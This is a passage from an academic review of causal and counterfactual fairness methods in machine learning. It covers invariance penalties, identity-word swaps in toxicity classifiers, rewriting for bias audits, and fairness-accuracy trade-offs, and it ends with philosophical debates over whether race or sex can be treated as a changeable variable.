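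Quinzan and colleagues also compared their penalty with that of Veitch and colleagues, using simulated data with a hidden common cause that violated their own theorem's assumptions. The two penalties performed almost identically in the causal structure. In the anti-causal structure with γ = 1, the newer penalty gave a VCF of 1.48, compared with 1.88 for the older one, but its squared error was about 40 percent higher. Its main practical advantage therefore seems to be that it can handle a wider range of graphs and variables. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes another penalty for conditional independence and tests it on Quinzan and colleagues' benchmarks.

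Quinzan and colleagues had to use a fitted model to estimate the counterfactuals for the Adult income data, with gender and age as the protected attributes. When the penalty was strong enough to bring the estimated VCF close to zero, accuracy was about the same as when they used only variables that gender and age do not affect, as expected from the argument above. In the 2024 published version, they admit that they struggled to find convincing real examples where their assumptions might hold, because one can usually think of a hidden common cause for any missing arrow.

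### Swapping identity words

Comparing a model's outputs on a real input and an edited version of it tests individual predictions rather than group statistics. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this for classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance.

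They define counterfactual token fairness as the requirement that swapping one identity word for another never changes the prediction by more than a chosen amount. They compared three ways of achieving it:

- **Blindness** replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder.
- **Counterfactual augmentation** adds edited copies of comments to the training data, with the same labels as the originals.
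- **Counterfactual logit pairing** adds a penalty for differences between the model's raw scores on a comment and on its edited copy.

The researchers trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested on short comments from another forum. They used 35 identity words in training and held others back. The table shows the predicted toxicity of the two example sentences and the average change in the prediction when they swapped identity words in non-toxic comments.

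| Method | Change, training words | Change, held-out words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness and logit pairing almost eliminated the changes for words on the training list, and no method made the classifier worse overall at ranking toxic comments above non-toxic ones. But even the best method reduced the change for held-out words by only about a sixth, so the models had mostly learned to ignore particular words rather than references to identity in general. Invariant predictions can also still be wrong, as when the blind model rated both harmless sentences as probably toxic.

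Augmentation did better in the simulations of Quinzan and colleagues, who made 50 copies of each record, gave the copies new values of A and kept the label. This reduced the VCF by about two thirds compared with a model that ignored A, and the squared error was very small. Their own penalty with γ = 1 reduced the VCF by 96 percent, but its error was almost as large as the error of the model that ignored A.

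Copying the label is appropriate only if the edit would not change the right answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult, whereas "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should treat them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Their ordinary model correctly classified 83 toxic comments that the model with strong logit pairing got wrong, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The reverse was true of 20 comments, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

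They hoped to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where asymmetry should be rarer. But the average change for toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity words and used it in toxic comments too.

Garg and colleagues state that they change words, not anyone's actual identity. Their test covers a surface cue and misses even simple cases where several words would change together, such as turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple".

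### Rewriting whole comments

A language model can change several words consistently. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) gave Google's LaMDA model a comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The model produced up to 16 rewrites, and automatic filters chose the best one. Three of the researchers then rated the results, counting a rewrite as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same toxicity label and stayed reasonably close to the original meaning.

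They compared this with two methods based on word lists, using 200 non-toxic comments about Islam, and then measured how the good edits changed the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier:

| Method | Good edits | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the listed words | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Replace them with Christian equivalents | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Rewrite with a language model | 62.3% | −0.15 |

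Word replacement produced the most good edits but found only about half as much bias as the other methods. The averages cover different sets of comments, because each method succeeded on different ones, but a difference would be expected even on the same comments because the methods test different things. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" tests whether the classifier treats two religions differently. Deleting the reference, or replacing it with something unrelated to religion, also tests whether any mention of religion raises the score. A developer who used only the first test could conclude that a classifier was nearly fair when it was biased against religious people in general.

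Word replacement lost its advantage on comments about Jewish people, transgender people and sexual orientation. It succeeded about as often as the language model, 35 to 50 percent of the time, though the test used only 20 comments per group. Part of the reason is that people rarely name majority groups, so a phrase like "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender athletes to mind and the edit doesn't remove the reference.

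The language model had a similar problem, as 29 percent of its rewrites of the comments about Islam still referred to the religion, directly or indirectly. This kind of error hides bias, because a classifier may react to the reference that remains in both versions. A rewrite can also change too much, such as the tone or topic, which can make an unbiased classifier look biased. Fryer and colleagues used human ratings to limit both errors. Even a perfect rewrite keeps the rest of the comment fixed, so it tests how the classifier responds to the reference itself, which is only one of several ways religion can affect its output. For example, a person with a different religion might have written about something else.

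### Imperfect rewrites in audits of language and reward models

Rewriting errors matter even more when an audit looks for small effects. In the clinical test by Yang and colleagues, paraphrasing changed the model's answers about as often as swapping the patient's gender. Swapping a name or pronoun is also an incomplete test, because it doesn't change any symptoms, treatment or medical history that would have been different for a patient of another gender.

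A paraphrase shows how much a model reacts to rewording in general, but it does not remove the side effects of a specific rewrite. Reber and colleagues designed RATE to remove these side effects when evaluating reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Suppose we want to know how much a reward model favours longer answers. A rewriting model lengthens an answer but also corrects its grammar. The score rises from 5 to 6.5, but the extra length adds only 0.5 points and the corrected grammar adds the other point.

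RATE rewrites the answer a second time to make it short again. This version keeps the corrected grammar and scores 6. The effect of length is the difference between the two rewrites' scores, 6.5 − 6 = 0.5. The method works when both rewrites have the same side effects. If lengthening adds examples that shortening then removes, the method still counts their value as an effect of length. A good rewrite can come close to the full counterfactual because length is a property of the answer, not of a person with a history.

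Developers can also add an invariance penalty when they train a reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes this to stop the model from rewarding irrelevant properties of an answer. The method needs no rewritten answers, but it has the same limits as the penalties of Veitch and colleagues. It controls the distribution of scores, not individual scores, and if longer answers are better for some questions, a penalty on length can remove useful information.

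### Editing chest X-rays

Machine-learning models can often identify a patient's race from an X-ray, although doctors cannot, so nobody knows which details an edit should change. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, let a generative model learn this from data. Their test has four steps:

1. One network compresses an X-ray into a numerical code.
2. A second network changes the code so that it contains as little information as possible about the patient's self-reported race.
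3. A diffusion model, which builds images by gradually removing noise, generates versions of the X-ray for Asian, Black and white patients from the same code.
4. A statistical test checks whether the diagnostic model's outputs depend on which race the diffusion model used.

They first tested 1,000 classifiers on artificial data with known counterfactuals. They grouped the classifiers by the share of cases in which the expected prediction would stay the same if the attribute changed. The test detected bias in 96.1 percent of classifiers with a share below 0.8 and in 22.0 percent of those with a share above 0.8. The researchers count the second group of detections as false alarms, but some may be correct, since a classifier just above the cutoff could still change its prediction in almost a fifth of cases.

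On two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the test detected bias in about 96 percent of the more biased classifiers and 15 percent of the less biased ones. Tests based on demographic parity and equality of opportunity were much less consistent. But the researchers had no true counterfactuals for these X-rays, so they used their own image codes to decide which classifiers were biased. An error in the codes could affect both the test and the standard they judged it by. They acknowledge that this measure is only a proxy, and the results on artificial data are stronger evidence.

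The formula given for the test also has a problem, because it compares one output with a sum over all the racial groups. A classifier that gave every patient a positive diagnosis would fail, although it is perfectly invariant. The low alarm rates suggest that the paper's program calculates something else. The chosen test also compares averages, so it can miss changes that go in opposite directions for different patients.

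Before editing, a classifier could distinguish real X-rays of two racial groups almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers converted one group's images to the other race, the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.59. Another classifier could barely tell generated images from real ones. These results show that the edits changed the apparent race and looked realistic, but not that they left signs of disease unchanged. If a disease is more common in one group, removing all information about race from the code could also remove some information about the disease, so Ma and colleagues recommend that radiologists inspect the images.

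Even with perfect images, the test would cover only the effect of race on the X-ray's appearance with anatomy and disease held fixed, so it would miss any effect of race on a patient's health through, for example, living conditions or access to care.

### Comparing a complainant with two groups

For tabular data, a structural causal model can supply the indirect effects that edited texts and images leave out. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) uses such a model to extend situation testing, a method for investigating discrimination complaints. In ordinary situation testing, an investigator finds people similar to the complainant, both in the complainant's group and in the other group, and compares the decisions they received.

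Alvarez and Ruggieri give the example of a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a bank balance of 7,048 who has been refused a loan. Because gender may have affected both figures, they use the causal model to calculate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare women who resemble her with men who resemble this counterfactual man. Ordinary situation testing would instead compare women and men who all have about her actual salary and balance.

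Comparing several people on each side makes it possible to calculate the uncertainty, which courts often require. Suppose the bank rejected 12 of the 15 most similar women and 6 of the 15 most similar men. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 72 points. This interval covers only chance variation among the people compared, not uncertainty about the causal model, which in this example assumes additive noise and no hidden common causes. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that such a model has no ground truth and represents an agreed view of the problem.

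In experiments, the new method found more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing, but that alone does not make it more accurate. If men have higher salaries in the causal model and the bank favours high salaries, the comparison will tend to show a larger gap. The method tests the full counterfactual, so it counts influence through salary even if a court would accept salary as a legitimate basis for lending. A path-specific version would need to leave salary unchanged and adjust only the variables on barred paths.

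The method also flagged cases of discrimination when the model was counterfactually fair. This can happen near the boundary between acceptance and rejection, where a bank might refuse both the woman and her male counterpart but accept most of the men who resemble him. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard this as evidence of discrimination that comparing her only with her counterpart would miss. One could reply that the bank would have refused her as a man too, so the evidence concerns how it treats people like her rather than how it treated her.

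Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested for discrimination on two attributes at once, such as gender and race. One test checks each attribute separately and requires discrimination on both. They say this is the only form that the law recognises. The other test changes both attributes together, so that a non-white woman's counterfactual is a white man. The separate tests missed cases that the combined test found, as legal scholars had feared, so an audit that changes one attribute at a time can miss discrimination against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

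## Does removing an attribute's influence cost accuracy or welfare?

Kusner and colleagues' fair models predicted law-school grades slightly less accurately than a model that used race and sex. In the hiring example, the counterfactually fair predictor had more than seven times the error of the unconstrained one. Both comparisons used data like the training data. The loss from imposing fairness can look much smaller if the model is used in a population where the association between attribute and label has changed, and much larger if it is measured by the outcomes of the decisions.

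### Accuracy on familiar data

On data like the training data, the best predictor under a fairness constraint cannot be more accurate than the best one without it, because the fair predictor is also available without the constraint. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate how much each causal path contributes to this lost accuracy. Their path-specific excess loss is the extra error from removing the effect along one more path, while keeping the accepted effects as large as they are for the real outcome.

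In a version of their linear example, A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, M = A + noise and Y = A + M + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1.

| Effects removed | Predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | A + M | 1 |
| Direct | M + 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Indirect | A + 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Direct and indirect, each set to zero | 1 | 3 |
| Only their total (counterfactual fairness) | M − A + 1 | 2 |

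Removing the direct effect first raises the error by 0.25, and then removing the indirect effect raises it by another 1.75. In the opposite order, removing the indirect effect adds 1.25 and removing the direct effect adds 0.75. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average over all possible orders, which here attributes 0.5 to the direct effect and 1.5 to the indirect effect. Setting both effects to zero raises the error this much because a linear predictor then has to drop M completely, including the variation in M that is unrelated to A. The counterfactually fair predictor keeps that variation and has a smaller error.

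One study predicted salaries from 2018 US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. None of its fairness constraints reduced the error. Removing the indirect effect of gender, which runs through family status, education and work, reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gender gap the most for each unit of accuracy lost.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that, from a causal viewpoint, fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Some researchers have found little or no trade-off, but they often studied equalized odds, which permits a perfect predictor, or calibration, which the most accurate score already satisfies. The European Court of Justice has, in some rulings, accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as support for a business-necessity defence.

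### When the association changes

A model that exploits an association can fail badly when the association changes. Suppose half of all film reviews are favourable. In the training data, 90 percent of the favourable reviews are of horror films and 90 percent of the unfavourable ones are of comedies. As before, the word "superb" appears in 80 percent of favourable reviews and 10 percent of unfavourable ones. The most accurate classifier uses only genre, because the word is never strong enough evidence to outweigh genre, and it is right 90 percent of the time. An invariant classifier that uses only "superb" is right 85 percent of the time. In a population where genre and rating are unrelated, the genre classifier's accuracy falls to 50 percent, and if the association reverses, it falls to 10 percent. The invariant classifier's accuracy stays at 85 percent in both cases.

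Veitch and colleagues call two populations causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same distribution of labels, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or in how cases enter the data. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns the most accurate invariant predictor in the training population. It is also the most accurate invariant predictor in every causally compatible population if one of these conditions holds:

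- The label affects the input.
- The input affects the label, the association comes only from selection, and it is purely spurious.
- The input affects the label, the association comes only from confounding and is purely spurious, and the unaffected part of the input and the confounder U have separate, additive effects: Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + h(U) + noise.

The proof assumes squared error or cross-entropy as the measure of error. The best invariant prediction is then the average of Y given X_Z^⊥, which has to be the same in both populations. In the film example, a different mix of genres does not change how often "superb" appears in favourable reviews, and the share of favourable reviews is the same by definition, so Bayes' rule gives the same prediction in both populations. With confounding, U is independent of X_Z^⊥, so under the additive equation it only adds a constant to the average. This constant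 is the same in both populations because the labels have the same average.

Additivity matters because the confounder could otherwise change how the unaffected part relates to the label. If comments about fabric earned "helpful" votes from clothing buyers but lost them from book buyers, the best prediction would depend on the mix of products, so a model could not learn the best prediction for one mix from any amount of training data from another.

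Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with each other, so some other predictor might do better. Theorem 4.4 compares predictors by their worst performance across all causally compatible populations. Under the conditions of Theorem 4.2, no predictor has a better worst case than the best invariant one if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. This is because a predictor can beat the best invariant one in a given population only by exploiting particular combinations of Z and Y, such as favourable reviews of horror films. A different selection rule could make the opposite combinations common, and the predictor would do worse in that population.

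If the association is not purely spurious, requiring invariance can worsen predictions in every population. In Veitch and colleagues' example, X is 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. Predicting Y = 1 whenever X = 1 then outperforms every invariant predictor, whatever the association between Y and Z.

Even when the theorem applies, having the best worst-case performance is useful only if bad cases are likely enough. In the film example, the genre classifier is still better wherever genre matches the rating more than 85 percent of the time.

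### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested these predictions with their models trained on Amazon reviews. The label matched the sentiment 30 percent of the time in the training data, and they built test sets in which it matched more or less often. The accuracy of models without a penalty fell sharply as the match rate moved away from 30 percent. When the label was the number of "helpful" votes and the match rate was 80 percent, the unpenalised model did worse than chance. Models with the penalty that matched the causal structure were somewhat less accurate on data resembling the training set, but their accuracy fell much less on the other test sets.

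The researchers also used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the label affects the text. They often used words like "not" when writing contradictions, and a model can learn to rely on these words.

Veitch and colleagues grouped the pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation word, then measured accuracy in the worst-performing group. This measure is useful because accuracy cannot fall below it in any population that differs only in the proportions of these groups. The conditional penalty, which fits this causal structure, greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every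 pair the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

### Detecting pneumonia without relying on sex

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) connects this kind of robustness to equalized odds. Its example is a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, where both the disease and the patient's sex affect the image. The paper calls a model risk-invariant if its average loss stays the same however strongly sex and pneumonia are associated, provided the overall share of patients with pneumonia does not change. This condition is weaker than counterfactual invariance and doesn't require specifying how a patient's X-ray would have looked if their sex had been different.

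Equalized odds implies risk invariance in this setting. If men and women with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of predictions, they also have the same average loss, so changing the proportion of women among the sick or the healthy does not change the average loss. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate risk-invariant model satisfies equalized odds, and that it violates demographic parity whenever sex and pneumonia are associated. Enforcing equalized odds therefore lowers accuracy on data like the training data but does not reduce the best accuracy a risk-invariant model can achieve.

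These results assume that the signs of pneumonia can be read from the image without knowing the patient's sex. A similar assumption about reading heart recordings without knowing the patient's age would fail, because the same heart condition looks very different in a child's recording and an adult's.

One experiment used 21,232 X-ray studies, selected to leave out many healthy women so that women made up 90 percent of the pneumonia cases and 10 percent of the healthy cases. An ordinary neural network was the best at distinguishing sick from healthy patients in data with this imbalance, but its performance fell quickly as the imbalance changed. A penalty for violating demographic parity made the model use sex in the opposite direction.

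A penalty that directly enforced equalized odds left the model somewhat reliant on sex. The most robust method weighted patients so that sex and pneumonia were independent in the training data, then penalised differences between men and women. Based on the figures above, a man with pneumonia would count 6.6 times and a woman with pneumonia about 0.4 times. This model was less accurate than the ordinary network on data similar to the training data, but more accurate in the populations that differed most from it.

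Makar and D'Amour attribute the direct penalty's weakness to the small groups it compares. Training used batches of 64 images, so a typical batch would contain about 19 pneumonia cases, only two of them men. The weighted penalty uses the whole batch, although extreme weights can make it unstable too. The researchers created the imbalance themselves, so the experiment shows what happens under a known shift but not how often such shifts occur in hospitals.

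### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Anthis and Veitch consider a target population without the selection that biased the training data. They prove (Theorem 1) that the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors, fair or unfair, in the target population. They assume that the association between A and Y is purely spurious and comes from selection on either the predictors or the label. If it comes from selection on the label, they also assume that the biased and target populations have the same distribution of labels.

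They tested this on the Adult income data with the simulated attribute and the three kinds of bias described earlier. The "unaware" model did not receive the attribute, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target data:

| Bias | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, target | Unaware, target | Fair, target | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
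| Selection on label | 87.71% | 86.10% | 85.66% | 86.52% | 86.63% | 86.55% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.59% | 86.58% | 87.00% | 86.98% | 86.99% | 86.80% |
| Measurement error | 82.83% | 76.95% | 80.31% | 81.14% | 82.04% | 86.74% |

With selection on the label, the fair predictor was 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased data and about 1 point more accurate on the target. It also scored slightly higher than the model trained on the target, probably by chance. The unaware model did almost as well, so most of the gain came from leaving the attribute out.

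With selection on predictors, fairness made no real difference on either dataset. In this case, the attribute carries no information about the label beyond what the unaffected part of the input provides, even in the biased data, so using it doesn't improve the ordinary model's predictions.

The theorem does not cover measurement error, which is the hardest case. The fair predictor beat the ordinary one on the target but scored 4.7 points below the model trained on the target. The fair predictor had learned from incorrect labels, and removing the attribute's influence does not correct them.

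### Accuracy in an imagined world

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, measured accuracy in a hypothetical world where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. In simulations, they trained models on ordinary data with increasingly strong penalties for violating demographic parity. As the penalty grew, accuracy fell on ordinary test data but rose on data from the hypothetical world. The conflict between group fairness criteria also disappears in that world, because the groups have equal base rates by construction.

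To approximate such a world with real data, Leininger and colleagues used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9 percent of white applicants and 48.6 percent of Black applicants. The researchers adjusted the records, including the approvals, so that the groups had similar distributions but people kept their rank within their own group.

Models trained and tested on the adjusted records ranked a random approved applicant above a random rejected one with probability 0.712 or 0.713, depending on the method of adjustment, compared with 0.716 for a model trained and tested on the original records. Differences between the groups in approval rates, error rates and the reliability of positive predictions fell from as much as 19 percentage points to at most 2.5.

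These scores do not show that fairness has no downside in real lending, because each model had to predict different labels. Leininger and colleagues justify the adjusted labels by assuming that differences between the groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. This may be reasonable if the label is a past approval, which could have been prejudiced, but it is harder to accept if the label is repayment. A borrower who is poor because of past discrimination may still default, causing a real loss to the lender and damaging the borrower's credit. In contrast, Anthis and Veitch's target can be an actual population, such as all patients instead of only those who had a lab test.

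### Policies that every decision-maker would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues judge fairness definitions by the outcomes of decisions. In their college example, a decision-maker values each admission at the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, plus a bonus λ ≥ 0 if the applicant belongs to a group that the college wants to represent better. Decision-makers can disagree about the size of λ, but they rank applicants within each group the same way. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy that respects the limit on places is strictly better for all of these decision-makers.

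Suppose a college admits one applicant and rejects another from the same group who is more likely to graduate. Swapping them raises the expected number of graduates and leaves diversity unchanged, so every decision-maker prefers the swap, whatever weight λ they give to diversity. A policy can therefore avoid domination only if it has a cutoff for each group and admits the applicants above it.

With two groups and a fixed number of places, such policies let the college choose only how to divide the places between the groups. Counterfactual equalized odds requires both groups to have the same admission rate among applicants who would graduate, and the same rate among those who would not. The college can divide the places to meet the first requirement, but the second then holds only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would break it.

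Nilforoshan and colleagues formalize this argument. They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness, path-specific fairness or counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. They prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal definitions. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding and can sometimes avoid domination, but they show that it also leads to dominated policies in some common cases where the group the college wants to represent better has a lower average graduation rate.

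### When fairness requires a lottery

They also simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of whom belonged to the target group. Applicants in the target group had fewer educational opportunities (E), which reduced their preparation (M) and their test scores. The test score was 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M plus noise, averaging 51 in the target group and 60 in the other. The college saw only race and test score, and could admit half of the applicants.

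For every causal definition tested, another policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class than the best policy the definition allowed. Counterfactual fairness was one of the worst definitions, because the best policy it allowed was a lottery that admitted each applicant with probability one half. The simulation's equations imply that roughly 62 percent of the students admitted by this lottery would graduate. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, roughly 77 percent would graduate, and the class would be just as diverse.

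The proof that counterfactual fairness requires a lottery has four steps:

1. Find the combination of race and score with the highest chance of admission, p. Suppose it belongs to group 0.
2. In group 1, these applicants would have had various scores. Fairness requires their average chance of admission over those scores to be p as well.
3. No chance of admission is higher than p, so the average can equal p only if the chance is p at each of those scores. If every score is possible, everyone in group 1 has chance p.
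4. Every applicant in group 0 would therefore have had chance p in group 1, so fairness requires the same chance in group 0.

This resembles Fawkes and Evans's result that an invariant predictor is usually constant if Z affects all its inputs. If the college also knew something that race did not affect, such as age in this example, it could base admission on that but would still have to ignore test scores.

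The lottery arises only if the effect of race varies among applicants with the same score. Without the term E × M, changing any applicant's race would shift their score by exactly 8 points. The college could then set the target group's cutoff 8 points lower, which would be counterfactually fair. This policy would not be dominated, because no other policy could produce more graduates without admitting fewer people from the target group.

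Even a tiny E × M term would bring back the lottery, although the two-cutoff policy would still treat almost every applicant the same in both worlds. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to requiring exact counterfactual fairness, but it has much less bearing on approximate fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect race to affect test scores in complex ways, so they think exact shifts are rare in practice.

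### How defenders of causal fairness can reply

Plečko and Bareinboim favour causal definitions but accept that enforcing them causes some loss. They cite Nilforoshan and colleagues' result and respond by measuring the loss from constraining each path, so that people can decide which constraints are worthwhile.

Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a way to carry out a value judgement about which information to remove from a predictor. On this view, fairness limits what a decision may depend on, whatever the outcomes. The dominance theorem, by contrast, assumes that decision-makers care only about graduation and diversity. Someone who also objects to race influencing a decision could prefer a dominated policy. That seems reasonable when the loss in graduation or diversity is small, but it is difficult to defend a lottery that reduces the number of admitted students who graduate by about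 a fifth.

A defender could instead assume that race shifts everyone's score equally, as in many worked examples of counterfactual fairness. But Silva says that the original paper used such models as illustrations, not as a general rule, so the assumption needs support in each case.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and choose the policy with the best expected outcomes, counting diversity as one of them. They acknowledge that it is hard in practice to estimate what the decisions would cause and to find out how much people value each outcome. Their approach also needs causal reasoning, but about the effects of decisions rather than the effects of race.

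### Why the results are compatible

The robustness theorems of Veitch and colleagues and of Anthis and Veitch concern which predictor is accurate after a spurious association changes or disappears, whereas the dominance theorems of Nilforoshan and colleagues concern which policy gives the best outcomes in a population that stays the same. In their simulation, race affects preparation, which affects graduation, so the association between race and graduation is real and would persist in any population with the same equations.

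If instead race did not affect preparation and the college could observe preparation directly, admitting the best-prepared applicants would be counterfactually fair and would produce the most graduates. No other policy could be better for every decision-maker, because those with λ = 0 care only about graduation.

The dominance theorem does not cover this case because, for counterfactual fairness, it assumes that an applicant's value to the college under one race never determines their value under another. Here the two values are equal apart from the bonus. The robustness theorems do not help the firm in the hiring example, because ties to business clubs increase sales there. A predictor that removes the attribute's influence through those ties will be less accurate wherever the same equations hold.

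## Can race or sex be treated as a variable that is changed?

The comparisons of accuracy and welfare all rely on quantities like X(a), the features a person would have had with a different race or sex. Such a quantity may not have a definite value, even though we can write a symbol for it. Anthis and Veitch illustrate the difficulty with Bob, an imaginary Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm has rated as likely to reoffend. The rating reflects where he has lived, his jobs and his criminal record. To check whether it is counterfactually fair, we need to know how Bob would have been rated if he were white. Bob being white could mean that he was born to white parents, that his parents were born to white parents, or that something changed even earlier. His white parents might have raised him in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a mostly white one.

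Whether a risk score is counterfactually fair to Bob can depend on what we mean by "if Bob were white". Suppose the score depends only on where a defendant grew up. It is counterfactually fair to Bob if his white parents would have raised him in the same neighbourhood, since his score would not change, but it may not be if they would have lived elsewhere. More data on Bob would not settle this, because the disagreement is about how to interpret the phrase. Anthis and Veitch do not try to resolve it.

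### Holland's rule

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin raised an older objection, summed up in their slogan "no causation without manipulation". In their view, a cause must be something that one could, at least hypothetically, do to a person. A drug can be a cause because the same patient could take it or not take it. Holland held that an attribute such as race or sex cannot, because changing it would alter a person so much that they would no longer be the same person.

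Bob's case raises a separate problem, which would remain even if we could manipulate race. Someone able to change the past would still have to choose which part of it to change. Conversely, a counterfactual can be clear even if nobody could bring it about. The economist James Heckman criticised Holland for confusing the definition of an effect with the practical problem of estimating it. That criticism seems right, but even if we reject Holland's rule, we still have to choose which white Bob to compare with the real one.

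### When the effects are part of the category

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the debate about manipulation misses the main problem. She takes the constructivist view that racial categories are products of history, including slavery, colonisation and segregation, and not biological facts. If race consists of social relations and meanings, nobody can change "race alone" and keep everything else about a person the same. She compares trying to do so to measuring the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay while holding history, institutions, language and culture fixed, which makes it unclear what is left to have an effect.

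In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this argument to causal graphs. They distinguish causing something from constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the throw and the break are separate events. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule, meaning that the molecule is made of them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. A graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" treats the religion and the practice as separate things. It also assumes modularity, which means that each causal mechanism in the graph can change without altering the others. Under modularity, every Catholic could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a Jewish temple, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can stop going to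 Mass, but they argue that the category would change if its defining beliefs and practices did.

They make the same argument about sex in the Berkeley admissions case. An arrow from sex to department choice implies that sex would mean the same thing in a society where women and men applied to study mathematics at equal rates. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so one cannot separate the effect of "sex itself" from its effect through department choice.

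They also ask why a direct effect of sex on admission would be wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but this would not be discrimination in the usual sense, because attached earlobes have no social significance. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would be wrong in a different way. The patterns that a graph shows as indirect effects therefore help explain why the direct effect would be wrong.

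This argument is most damaging to path-specific fairness, which has to separate the paths. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that path-specific methods still switch race between white and Black at the top of a diagram, and differ only in which resulting effects they keep. Counterfactual fairness changes the attribute and all its consequences, so it matters less whether department choice is an effect of sex or a part of it. The modeller still has to decide what to hold fixed, such as a student's underlying knowledge.

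A defender of either definition could also reply that testing whether a decision is fair to one applicant requires imagining a change only to that applicant, with society left as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow such individual changes but say that causal graphs are supposed to describe general relations. The defender's reply seems good enough for measuring the influence of race or sex on a decision, but it does not explain what makes that influence wrong.

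Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race could make sense of a counterfactual that changes a person's race. Racial sceptics believe that races do not exist, so there would be nothing to change. Constructivists keep the concept in order to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary it separately from that purpose. That leaves the view that race is a set of inherited physical traits, which they reject as scientifically outdated. Their dismissal of constructivism is rather quick, because we can imagine a person with a different social status, such as another citizenship, without thinking that the status is biological.

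Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that counterfactuals depend on a vague idea of similarity. On one standard account, "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" is true if she is admitted in the imaginary worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. People can reasonably disagree about which worlds those are. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want developers to state their view of what race is, whom they consulted about it, and why they held a person's other features fixed.

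### Race as shorthand for several changes

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of these objections in their 2017 paper. They described a change of race as shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For Bob, these might include a different name, a different school and different treatment by the police. Silva more bluntly uses the phrase "old favorite zombie" for the argument that, because race has many aspects and no single intervention clearly controls them all, no aspect of it can be a cause.

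This is a good answer to Holland's rule, and it means counterfactual fairness can still be used if the modeller lists the changes the shorthand covers. The result then applies only to that list, and the same predictor could be fair under one list but not another. Counterfactual invariance can also use a single item from the list as Z, such as the neighbourhood where someone grew up.

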